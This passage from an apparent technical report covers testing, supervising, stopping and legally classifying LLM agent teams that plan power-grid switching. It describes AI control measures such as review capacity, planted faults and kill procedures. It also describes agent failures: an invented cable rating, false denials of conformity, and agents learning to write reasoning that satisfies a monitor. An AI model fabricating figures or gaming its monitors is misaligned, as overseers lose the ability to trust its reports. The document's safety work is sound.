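A system usually faces harder conditions in service than in simulation. To allow for this, Reid and colleagues proposed in a 2025 report that the failure rate in simulation be multiplied by a safety factor. If 2 of 1,000 simulated plans are dangerous and the factor is 5, the distributor should expect about 10 dangerous plans per 1,000 in service. They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting, but give no figures.

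The method does not work when the simulation produces no failures, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The distributor must instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1 per cent, and a factor of 5 raises it to 5 per cent, or as many as 50 dangerous plans a year. After 3,000 clean runs, the result is 0.5 per cent, or as many as five plans. The distributor must also use the upper bound when the simulation produces only a few failures. For two failures in 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.6 per cent, so the cautious estimate in the example above is about 3 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

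The upper bound allows for chance variation in the sample, and the safety factor allows for differences between the simulator and the control room. More simulated runs lower the bound but don't justify a smaller factor. The distributor can roughly estimate the factor by comparing stages. If 0.2 per cent of plans are dangerous in simulation and 0.8 per cent are dangerous in the isolated test with real records, a factor below 4 would be hard to defend.

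No safety factor can make up for a kind of failure that the simulator leaves out. For example, if every simulated cable has a real rating, the tests cannot show whether an agent would invent a missing one. The safety factor cannot predict how many failures will occur, so it is best used as a reason to demand a wide margin.

### How a good result can mislead

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures and supports the decision they base on it. In Chowdhury and Li's experiment, for example, every recorded agent response on the largest network had the required format. This is valid evidence that the agents can follow a format, but not that what they wrote was true. A test can also be invalid because it leaves out important cases or because its results do not carry over to real conditions.

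Rare events are the simplest problem. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 plans, 300 runs have a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing deliberately difficult scenarios rather than repeating normal ones many times. Because developers have a deadline to meet, Reid and colleagues also advise that the people who design these scenarios be independent of them, or at least have an incentive to find faults.

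Simulators leave out things that matter. When an action broke a voltage or current limit in Chowdhury and Li's simulation, the software cancelled it, restored the network's previous state and applied a penalty. That is a sensible way to compare planning methods, but operators of a real network cannot reset an overheated cable. A more detailed simulator does not always solve the problem because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a complex simulator may look realistic in general yet be hard to match to a particular network.

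Short runs can miss failures that need time to develop. If the testers clear the agents' memories after every outage, they will never see a false note from one outage affect the next. The distributor should also simulate a whole storm, with 24 faults in a row and no resets.

People watch the system more closely during a pilot than they will in service, and Reid and colleagues warn that this may hide coordination problems. Suppose the second engineer corrects three of the 50 pilot plans after the operator has approved them. The pilot ends without an incident, but the operator missed errors in 6 per cent of the plans, and no second engineer will check them in full service. The distributor should count every correction as a failure of the normal process.

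Testers use LLM judges to search long conversation logs for misunderstandings, but the results can mislead if nobody has compared them with human judgments. Suppose engineers read 200 logs and find misunderstandings in 20. A judge that never finds anything wrong would agree with them on 180 logs, or 90 per cent, while missing every misunderstanding. This judge would score 0 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

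Mazumder and Lia compared their judge with two human annotators on whether an agent had noticed a fault. The judge's kappa was 0.78 with one annotator and 0.72 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.75, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers still used fixed rules to decide whether an agent had passed, and used the judge only to help interpret the results.

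A judge that works well on one system may not work on another. Reid and colleagues advise repeating the comparison with people after any meaningful change to the tasks, the links between agents, or the models, including the judge's own. If engineers keep rewriting prompts until the judge's scores improve, they may end up with agents that score higher without making better plans, so the distributor should keep some logs that only people grade.

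### Tests on power and water tasks

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested single agents on 41 kinds of task from power engineering, such as setting a protection relay or restoring service after a fault. A program recalculated the physical result of each answer and ignored the agent's explanation, so a persuasive argument could not raise a bad plan's score. The strongest agents, which used GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5, scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on average. Four other models scored between 0.66 and 0.93 in one software framework and between 0.44 and 0.85 in another. GLM-4.6's score fell from 0.78 to 0.44 when only the framework changed, so a distributor can't rely on a model's published score if it runs the model in different software.

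In one failure, the reported fault current was a thousand times too small, the size of error that confusing amperes with kiloamperes would cause. The high scores do not show that the best agents are ready for a control room, because the test networks were small, each kind of task had only one published case, and the program used simplified calculations.

The benchmark also contained a mistake. In one task, the agents had to work out which section of a line was faulty. Three agents gave the same correct answer, but the program marked them all wrong because it placed the fault one point too far along the line. The benchmark's checks missed this because they used a reference solution built on the same code, much as the distributor's checker relied on the same summary as its planner. Trashchenkov recommends inspecting any failure shared by every agent, because the test may be wrong. On another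 task, about scheduling energy storage, inspection showed that the agents did share a weakness. The distributor should therefore have engineers work out some answers by hand.

Chowdhury and Li's restoration test shows how much a result can depend on the test's design. On the largest network, their agents restored 31 per cent more priority-weighted load than a conventional search program when each could take ten actions, but only 4 per cent more when each could take fifteen. The simulator also determined the available actions from the network's actual state, so the comparison does not measure how the agents would perform with a false record of that state.

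*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests more of an engineer's job. The agent has to inspect a network, choose tools, run simulations and write a report, and a hidden evaluator recalculates the results. In the pilot version, agents search for pairs of equipment failures that would overload a line.

In the water sector, *WaterAdmin* (2026) applies AI agents to optimising a community's water distribution. *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making* (2025) develops an interface through which an LLM can run EPANET, a simulator of water networks. A water company could use a similar interface for its first stage of testing. In telecommunications, Reid and colleagues give no error rate for Telstra's trial. Operators in both sectors would need to measure failure rates on their own networks, because a score on power-grid tasks is weak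 evidence of how well agents would handle pumps or telephone exchanges.

### Whether a general-purpose agent can be assessed at all

Before a system goes into service, conventional risk assessment requires a list of what it may do. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues explain that nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, and that many agent systems never leave the experimental phase because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. More test runs do not solve this, because any upper bound they provide applies only to situations like the ones tested.

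The usual answer is to narrow what the agent may do. An agent that can run any program on the distributor's computers has too many possible actions to list, but the planner can only write an ordered list of switches. If 12 switches are relevant to a fault, there are 11,880 ways to choose and order four of them. The distributor can use a power-flow calculation to check the one plan the planner proposes, rather than testing every plan in advance for every state of the network.

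One drawback of narrowing the actions, as Reid and colleagues note, is that it limits agents to more procedural tasks. The best reason to use an agent as the planner was that storms produce situations nobody has written rules for, and a fixed list of actions may exclude the one that is needed, such as connecting a mobile generator. Narrowing the actions also does not restrict what the agents read. A crew's report can contain anything, and the entry for people at work on a line can be "none" even when that is false.

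The 2026 report raises two other possibilities: approving each of an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, and letting the agent build up a record over time, as an apprentice does. The invented distributor does some of both, since the operator approves every plan and evidence builds up over the stages. But Reid and colleagues caution that nobody can hold an AI accountable the way they could an apprentice. The record also becomes much less useful when the supplier replaces the model.

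The objection is convincing when a general-purpose agent would have broad access to a control room, because no test could cover everything it might do. It is weaker for the planner, because each plan must pass both a calculation and a person's review before it is carried out. The tests have to measure how often a dangerous plan would get past both checks, which the distributor can do by planting faults.

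## Supervising and stopping the system in service

A system that tests well can still fail in service, so the invented distributor needs people to watch the agents and the links between them, review selected actions, intervene when something is wrong, keep the service going by other means, and find the cause afterwards. Its control-room operator does most of this during a shift, and its system owner leads any investigation.

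### What to watch

On the evening of the invented failure, a screen showing the state of each agent would have looked normal, because all five agents responded promptly and finished their tasks. The fault was in what the summariser passed to the planner. Reid and colleagues recommend showing overseers how information flows between agents, and giving every handoff a readable header that states the sender, the receiver, the task and its context. They also suggest keeping a readable record of changes to shared files. In the AI Village, such a record would have shown an agent creating the mailing-list file without a source.

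Some patterns in this traffic suggest a cascade or a false consensus.

| Signal | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents use a figure that traces back to one message | Cascade | The original record |
| "Probably 400" in one message becomes "400" in the next | Cascade | Where the first agent got the figure |
| The measured load differs from the load in the plan | Cascade that has reached the network | Every input to the plan |
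| An agent changes its verdict after seeing another's | Conformity | Whether it had any new evidence |
| All agents quickly pass a plan for an unusual fault | False consensus | The plan, from the original records |

Most alarms based on such patterns will be false. Suppose 5 plans in 1,000 contain a serious error, and an alarm goes off for 80 per cent of those and for 5 per cent of sound plans. It will go off about 54 times, and only 4 of those will be real. People who find nothing wrong a dozen times in a row may stop looking, so each alarm should come with the record that shows whether it is real.

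Other failures give no signal. They include an invented rating that looks normal and cites the correct record, a blind spot the agents share, an error in the equipment records, and a slow change in how agents use a word. The distributor can look for these failures only by comparing the agents' work with something outside the system. For example, an engineer could check 20 figures from recent summaries against the original records every week, and ask a crew to confirm a few of them on the equipment.

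### How much people can review

Suppose each of the five agents proposes 40 actions an hour during a busy shift, counting queries and handoffs as well as plans and notices. People need to review 15 per cent of these actions, at four minutes each. The work per hour is

5 × 40 × 0.15 × 4 = 120 reviewer-minutes

Two people could do this only if they never paused and the actions arrived at perfectly regular intervals. With four people, each would be busy half the time. If actions arrive at random and review times vary, the queue keeps growing with two reviewers. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly two minutes with three reviewers and about 20 seconds with four.

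The distributor has only two engineers on duty, and they also have to operate switches and talk to crews. At these rates they cannot supervise the agents properly. Limiting each agent to 20 actions an hour would bring the two engineers down to half load.

The 15 per cent should include every action that is hard to reverse or could do serious harm, which means every switching plan and every notice. Reid and colleagues would add actions that are novel or that an agent marks as uncertain, and leave low-risk, reversible ones to automatic rules. But an agent can be wrong without marking anything as uncertain, as the summariser was about the 400 amperes, so reviewers should also check a few actions chosen at random. Three an hour would add 12 minutes of work.

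A storm can produce more actions than any planned review capacity can handle. If it doubles the number of actions to 80 per agent, the reviews take 240 minutes of reviewers' time each hour. With three reviewers, the backlog grows by 15 actions an hour. After two hours, 30 actions are waiting and a new one waits about 40 minutes, by which time the switch positions in the plan may have changed.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When a reviewer's load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The distributor could stop the planner from starting new plans whenever the oldest plan has waited ten minutes for review, and let the operator choose which faults to handle next. The distributor should never treat an unanswered request as approved. Asking people to review faster would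 only hide the shortage of reviewers.

Sending more actions for human review can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judged actions by a coding agent. The reviewer caught every dangerous action at first, but after 25 reviews, reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When all 125 actions went to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. That share was lowest, at 42 per cent, when a program sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions for review.

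No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The formula has no term for rest, so it can't show how much a break would help. The distributor would have to measure how its own reviewers perform late in a shift.

### What a person's approval is worth

Many guidelines treat human approval as the main safeguard. An operator might consider it sufficient because no switch moves until a qualified person agrees, but critics reply that approval soon becomes a formality. The disagreement is largely about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

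The best evidence that human approval works comes from studies of experts doing their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not report the bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Three of the nine also tested experts this way, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. Control-room engineers are more like these experts than like crowd workers.

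Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the academy group was less susceptible to automation bias. The difference could be due to training, to the kind of person who chooses a military career, or to both.

But experts also accept wrong answers. *Black Box Warning*, an article about using LLMs in medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of a heart-rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when correcting took more work or when they viewed AI favourably.

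According to the research review in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices are more likely to monitor a system too little when it rarely fails. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. So if the agents improve, the operator may become less likely to notice their remaining mistakes. Earlier experiments disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work.

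Evidence from control rooms is scarce. *Understanding Is Key* observed railway signallers using automation in their normal work. Signallers who often intervened differed from those who rarely did more in how well they understood the automation than in how reliable they thought it was. Signallers who understood it better and had more faith in it were more content to leave it unmonitored. The study measured how often signallers intervened, not how many faults they missed, so their trust may have been justified.

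The clearest cases of approval as a formality come from people who use agents on their own computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. Nobody supervised these users, and the reports can't show how often an approval prevented harm.

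Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also wears away the skills it requires. They draw on an irony of automation that the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They also cite experienced programmers who assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. An operator could easily trust the checker's pass in the same way.

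Human approval is therefore worth having, but it is not enough when one mistake can injure somebody. In the earlier estimate, based on assumed figures, 17 errors per 1,000 plans got past both the distributor's checking programs. An operator who caught three-quarters of them, as the clinicians did with the wrong diagnoses, would still let about four through each year.

The distributor can make approval more useful by clearly showing the operator the effect of a command, such as "Cable N7 will carry 380 amperes; its rating is missing", rather than only the command, "Close tie switch T4". The operator also needs options besides approving or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes systems that mark irreversible actions and let people change a proposed action or redirect an agent partway through. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example,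 a person can confirm an action or take back control to change its details.

### Planting errors in live work

The distributor can plant errors among the plans its operators review to find out whether they are actually checking them. Reid and colleagues recommend using invented failures, outputs known to be bad and replays of near misses. Testers plant similar faults before the system enters service, but the errors planted during review test the operators rather than the system.

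A planted plan must never reach the network. A program should block it even if the operator approves it, and immediately notify the operator that it was a test. A sound plan for the same outage should be ready by then, so that customers do not wait longer because of the exercise. If the distributor can't guarantee both, it should use simulated shifts instead.

Suppose the distributor plants 40 faulty plans in a year and the operators catch 34, or 85 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 94 per cent. If the operators caught 19 of 20 on quiet days and 15 of 20 during storms, fatigue or haste might be the reason. But even if storms made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in nearly one year in five. To find out whether storms matter, the distributor would have to combine several years' results or run more tests in simulated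 storms.

Operators can miss errors without being careless. Reid and colleagues advise comparing what reviewers catch at work with what they catch when they have enough time and information. If operators catch 34 of 40 faults and rested engineers with the original records catch 38, workload and screen design probably account for most of the difference. More attentive operators would not have caught the remaining two, which the engineers also missed.

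The distributor also has to count the sound plans that operators reject, because an operator who rejected every plan would catch every planted fault. A very short approval time is a useful warning sign, though a weaker one than a missed fault. An operator who approves a long plan in 15 seconds has probably not checked it, but one who takes four minutes may not have checked it either.

Operators should know that the tests take place, but not when. Knowing this may lead them to check plans more carefully, which is useful in itself but makes the results somewhat optimistic. If managers used the results to punish people, operators might start returning every doubtful plan or hiding their mistakes.

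### Stopping the agents

Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access, roll back staged actions and force manual operation. Any operator on duty should be able to take these steps without asking a manager, but restarting can wait for the system owner's approval. The invented distributor might use the following procedure.

1. **Halt new actions.** A program outside the agents stops giving them work and holds every plan and notice that has not gone out.
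2. **Revoke permissions.** The program disables all five identities, along with any authority that one agent has passed to another.
3. **Stop spawned agents.** The stop signal passes from each agent to any it has started. The operator then checks the platform's list of running agents, since one that lost its parent may not have received the signal. The distributor allows no spawned agents, so finding one would be an incident in itself.
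4. **Bring the equipment to a safe state.** The operator uses meters and switch indicators for this, not the agents' summary.
5. **Return to manual or conventional control.** Engineers plan from the original records, while relays and other ordinary automation continue to work.
6. **Quarantine shared memory.** Staff copy the agents' notes and files for the investigation and prevent any agent from reading them.
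7. **Restore a verified state.** The system owner loads a saved state from before the error and has the agents' stored facts checked against the records.

The newest saved state may be the wrong one to load. If the summariser recorded a false rating on Tuesday and nobody noticed until Friday, the states saved on Wednesday and Thursday contain it too.

Stopping in the middle of a switching sequence can be dangerous. After a repair, the operator moves customers back to their own feeder. To avoid interrupting their supply, the operator may connect them to that feeder before opening the tie switch, which briefly joins the two feeders. If everyone stopped at that moment, the feeders would stay joined. Current could then flow from one substation to the other through cables not meant to carry it, and a single fault could cut off both feeders.

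The agents should therefore stop at once, but the switching should stop only at a safe point. Every plan should mark its safe points in advance. A six-step plan has five places between steps where switching could stop, and the distributor can simulate a stop at each. If the operator suspects that the remaining steps are wrong, going back to the last safe point is usually better than continuing, and an engineer should check each step against the original records.

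The order of the procedure also depends on what the agents control. None of the distributor's agents can operate a switch, so revoking their permissions cannot interrupt a switching operation. In a system like Telstra's, revoking an agent's permissions while it is moving a network application might leave the application running nowhere, so the software should finish or undo the move first.

Staff may hesitate to stop the agents because doing so slows planning. In the earlier storm example, an engineer needed ten minutes to check an agent's plan and half an hour to make one by hand. If the operator stops the agents with 12 faults left, two engineers need three hours instead of one. The distributor should decide beforehand which events require a stop, such as finding an invented rating in a plan, so that nobody has to weigh that delay alone during a storm.

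### Running the service without them

The distributor must be able to work without its agents for much longer than one evening. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare operators for a serious cyberattack or a conflict. On the initiative's page, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that internet connections, vendors and service providers will be unreliable and that attackers will have some access to the OT network. It asks them to plan for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise replacing systems or changing to manual operation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) had already set a target of three months.

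The purpose of isolation is to keep supplying customers while disconnected, not to shut down. When CISA (2026) announced more detailed joint guidance in July, it called physical isolation the most effective way to reduce the risk. That guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), warns that isolation will force organisations to use manual processes and will interrupt communication between systems. It also gives a staged plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company:

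1. Cut off remote workers' access to OT.
2. Cut off remote access from within the company's own premises.
3. Disconnect OT from all other systems.
4. Disconnect less important links to other companies' OT.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The guidance covers cyberattacks, not faulty agents, but its third step would affect the distributor's agents. After the distributor cuts the connection to the control zone, the agents' copies of switch positions and meter readings stop updating, but the agents could keep writing plans from them. Time stamps should reveal this, but stopping the agents as part of the third step would be safer. Losing the internet connection would stop all five agents at once, because the model runs on a supplier's computers.

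The July guidance advises operators to define what triggers each step, keep a paper copy of the plan, and test the isolation of all vital systems together, because a partial test may miss a dependency. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, emphasises that CISA recommends drills as well as written procedures for switching to manual operation.

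The distributor's drills should include planning a restoration with the agents switched off and their summaries unavailable. An annual drill may not keep people in practice. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people, which also maintains the skill they need to judge the agents' work. If the distributor had ten engineers and they planned a tenth of the 1,000 annual restorations themselves, each would make about ten plans a year. The drills could show whether ten is enough.

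### Finding the cause

Investigators need intact logs to reconstruct what information each agent had. The distributor should therefore store its logs where no agent can change them, and record at least the following.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Full input and output of every model call, with the model version, the prompt and the identity of the running copy | What information did the agent have? |
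| Every query and its result, including blanks | Did the equipment record contain a rating? |
| Every handoff, shared file and memory entry, with times and readers | Where did the 400 go? |
| What the operator saw, for how long, and what the operator decided | Could the operator have caught the error? |
| Switch movements and meter readings, timed by the same clock | What happened on the network, and in what order? |

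In the hypothetical failure, investigators would work backwards from the overload to the plan, and from the plan to the 400 in the summary. The log of the summariser's query would show a blank record. Investigators could then simulate the evening 20 times with 400 in the summary and 20 times with "missing" in its place. If the planner produced the overload in 19 of the runs with 400 and in none of the runs with "missing", the made-up figure was very probably a cause.

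It was not the only cause. The overload would probably also be prevented in a replay where the checker could read the equipment records. The investigators should look for every change that would have stopped the failure, since the easiest one to make may be several steps away from the first mistake.

Asking the summariser why it wrote 400 would be much less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Reid and colleagues note that this text does not always match the strategy the model follows. An explanation given afterwards is even weaker evidence, because the model produces it as new text. Weng and colleagues, for example, recorded false denials of conformity.

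The written reasoning can still give investigators useful leads, because the model uses it to work towards an answer and some tasks are too hard to solve without writing out certain steps. If the summariser had written "no rating found, cables here are usually 400", investigators would know what to test in a replay. Reid and colleagues warn against including a monitor's scores for this reasoning in any training reward, because agents could then learn to write reasoning that satisfies the monitor.

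The distributor can test whether its engineers can reconstruct an ordinary evening from the logs before they have to reconstruct a storm, which will be harder. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of completed jobs and asking them to work out what happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened.

Sometimes the record is complete and no single agent is at fault. Suppose a cable is rated at 300 amperes. A meter showed a load of 180 five minutes ago, and the rules allow readings of that age, but the load has since risen to 186. The forecaster predicts that the disconnected customers will need 120 amperes, but they need 124, which is within its permitted error. The planner adds 180 and 120, gets 300, and closes the tie switch because the total is within the limit. The cable then carries 186 plus 124, or 310 amperes.

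Every agent followed its rules, so correcting one of them would not fix the problem. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say that it can be attributed only to the participating agents together. The system owner should therefore make the repair, because it sets the limits that apply to all of them. Requiring plans to leave 15 amperes unused would have prevented this overload, and so would a fresh meter reading combined with a smaller margin. A larger margin also leaves some customers without supply for longer, so the owner should replay past outages with each option. Any statutory incident report should describe how the agents' actions combined and not name whichever agent acted last.

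## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

After investigating a failure, the distributor may have to report it to an authority. The authority and the deadline depend on the country, the equipment and the harm, and in the EU they can also depend on how the law classifies the agents. From here on, the invented case assumes that the distributor supplies towns in an EU member state.

### Finding the duties that apply

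An operator can sort laws, rules and guidance by what happens if it ignores them. Ignoring a binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, can lead to a fine or an order to stop. Sector rules are also binding, but only on the companies and equipment they name, and they often appear in an operating licence or a technical standard. Ignoring a voluntary framework carries no penalty in itself, but a contract or licence can make the framework binding by referring to it, and a court may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The 2025 and 2026 security guidance on AI in operational technology and on AI agents is voluntary.

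A distributor should begin its search for legal duties with the rules on its service and equipment, because most of its duties apply whatever caused a failure. A duty to keep people away from live lines, for example, is the same whether an engineer or an agent made the mistake. The distributor should then look for rules on AI, work out its role under them and check when they start to apply. It should note which version of each text it relied on, because the EU changed some of these rules in 2026.

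### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that such a component is high-risk only if a member state has identified the company using it as a critical entity under a 2022 directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system would not be high-risk at a company without that status. The guidelines are not binding, but according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

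Deciding what counts as a safety component is the hard part. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition in July. The new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure endangers them.

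The Commission published its draft in May, before this change, and interprets the term more narrowly. Under the draft, the term covers systems that directly protect the infrastructure, but not those that only inform or support people. An operator that relies on the draft alone could overlook the part of the definition about failure.

The Omnibus also excludes systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, this exclusion takes effect on 2 August 2028. If that date is right, operators cannot rely on the exclusion during the first eight months of the Annex III duties, which start in December 2027.

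### Classifying the invented system

The distributor must assess its agents together when classifying them. Under the draft guidelines, AI systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision count as a single system, and the European Commission applies this to agents that work through linked actions. The load forecaster alone would not be high-risk, because the Commission lists demand forecasting as an example of a system outside that category. But in the chain, its forecast helps determine which switches the operator closes. The notice writer is the agent most likely to count as a separate system, because it starts work after the plan is approved.

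Classification depends on what the system is for, so human approval does not take it out of the category either. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of limited use for infrastructure.

In the Commission's examples, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability is high-risk. A tool that warns the control centre of a coming outage, so that staff can switch loads, is not. One reason it gives is that a false warning does not create an outage. A wrong switching plan can, as it did in the invented failure.

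The plan checker is the strongest reason to treat the chain as high-risk. Its purpose is to hold plans that would overload equipment or make a line live where people are working. This resembles one of the Commission's examples of a safety function, a system that prevents an operation from starting when it detects abnormal behaviour. If the checker is a safety component and the chain is one system, the whole chain is high-risk. A distributor with critical-entity status should therefore prepare for the high-risk duties, though it could argue that the chain is not high-risk.

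| Fact about the invented system | Effect on the classification |
|---|---|
| The member state has not identified the distributor as a critical entity | Not high-risk, on the Commission's reading |
| The agents only forecast demand, and other equipment handles safety | Probably not high-risk |
| A conventional power-flow program replaces the checker | Weaker case for high-risk, but a planner whose failure endangers people could still qualify |
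| Independent devices would stop every dangerous plan | Weaker case for high-risk |
| The agents' approval starts the switching without a person | Stronger case for high-risk |
| The distributor renames the checker a "planning assistant" but uses it as before | Probably no effect |

The relay in the invented case does not stop every dangerous plan, because a small overload would not trip it.

Under this classification, adding an AI checker can make a system high-risk, so an operator might be tempted to remove the checker. The operator could sensibly replace the checker's calculation with a conventional program, but removing the checker without a replacement would make the system less safe.

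### Duties of the provider and the deployer

The Annex III duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. They were delayed partly because technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

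According to McCann FitzGerald, systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The distributor should not count on this exemption, because it will need to change models and prompts and it is unclear which of those changes would be significant.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, and make logging and human oversight possible. It must also declare that the system meets the requirements before the system goes into service. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses compliance itself, so the Act does not guarantee an outside inspection.

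The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. It has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

The hypothetical distributor would be both provider and deployer, because it assembled the agents for its own use. Renting a model from a supplier does not make that supplier the provider of the restoration system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider simply by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose.

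The amended Act requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. They do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Duties that do not depend on AI

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies through national law to electricity distributors of medium size or larger. They must manage risks to the information systems they use, including risks from suppliers. Their management must approve the measures and can be held liable. The directive does not mention LLM agents, but distributors' agents are part of their information systems, so distributors must consider the risks to and from these agents even before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. The resilience directive separately requires critical entities to assess the natural and man-made risks that could disrupt their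 services.

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards become enforceable once FERC approves them. The federal law behind them excludes local distribution, which is mainly a matter for the states. The standards do cover transmission operators, and one standard, TOP-010, requires these operators to have procedures for the quality of the real-time data and analysis they use. That requirement would probably apply to an agent that summarised the state of the grid. NERC has also published advice on AI in real-time operations, but the advice is not enforceable.

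Some legal duties apply whether or not an operator uses AI. A 2018 federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the resilience of their computers and other automated systems. Telecommunications companies must report large outages to their federal regulator.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers electricity distribution networks that serve at least 100,000 customers. Rules made in 2023 require their operators to have a written risk management programme covering cyber, personnel, supply-chain, physical and natural hazards, and to reduce material risks as far as reasonably practicable. The rules treat storing sensitive operational information outside Australia as a material risk, so an operator that sends network diagrams to a model hosted abroad would have to address that risk.

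Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what agents can do and keep people accountable for them. Both this framework and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) are voluntary. A profile from NIST adapting its framework to critical infrastructure would also be voluntary unless a law or contract required its use.

### Do the rules cover interactions between agents?

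An operator could comply with a rule by assessing each agent separately and still miss failures caused by interactions between agents. Legal regimes differ in how well they guard against this.

| Regime | Legal force | Assessment of interactions between agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Partly required, for high-risk systems |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Not required by name; covers risks to information systems as a whole |
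| NERC standards | Binding for the bulk electric system | Not required by name; cover data, equipment and operations |
| Australian risk management rules | Binding for critical assets | Not required by name; cover any material risk |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Voluntary | Recommended; advises testing agents together as well as separately |
| NIST's AI framework | Voluntary | Not requested by name; considers an AI system in its context |
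| 2026 report by Reid and colleagues | Voluntary | Recommended; treats the whole multi-agent system as the subject of analysis |

The AI Act comes closest to a binding requirement. Providers must document how a high-risk system interacts with other AI systems and, where relevant, analyse those interactions when monitoring the system after deployment. If the distributor's five agents count as one system, the duties to manage risks and test the system also cover the links between the agents. The engineers' office assistants would probably be outside that system, so only the documentation and monitoring duties would cover their effect on the equipment records.

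But the Act does not specifically require a provider to plant faults and count how many its checkers miss together, so a provider might describe the links accurately and never discover that its agents share a blind spot.

### Reporting an incident

Reporting duties differ in what triggers them as well as in their deadlines.

| Rule | What has to be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for the disruption |
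| NIS2 | Incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that |
| Australia's 2018 Act | Cyber incidents that affect a critical asset | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 |

The hypothetical failure would probably not trigger the AI Act's reporting duty, since nobody was hurt and the supply could be restored, but it would if a line worker had been injured. Under the AI Act, a provider with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law has to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so the distributor should ask its regulator whether its NIS2 reports are enough.

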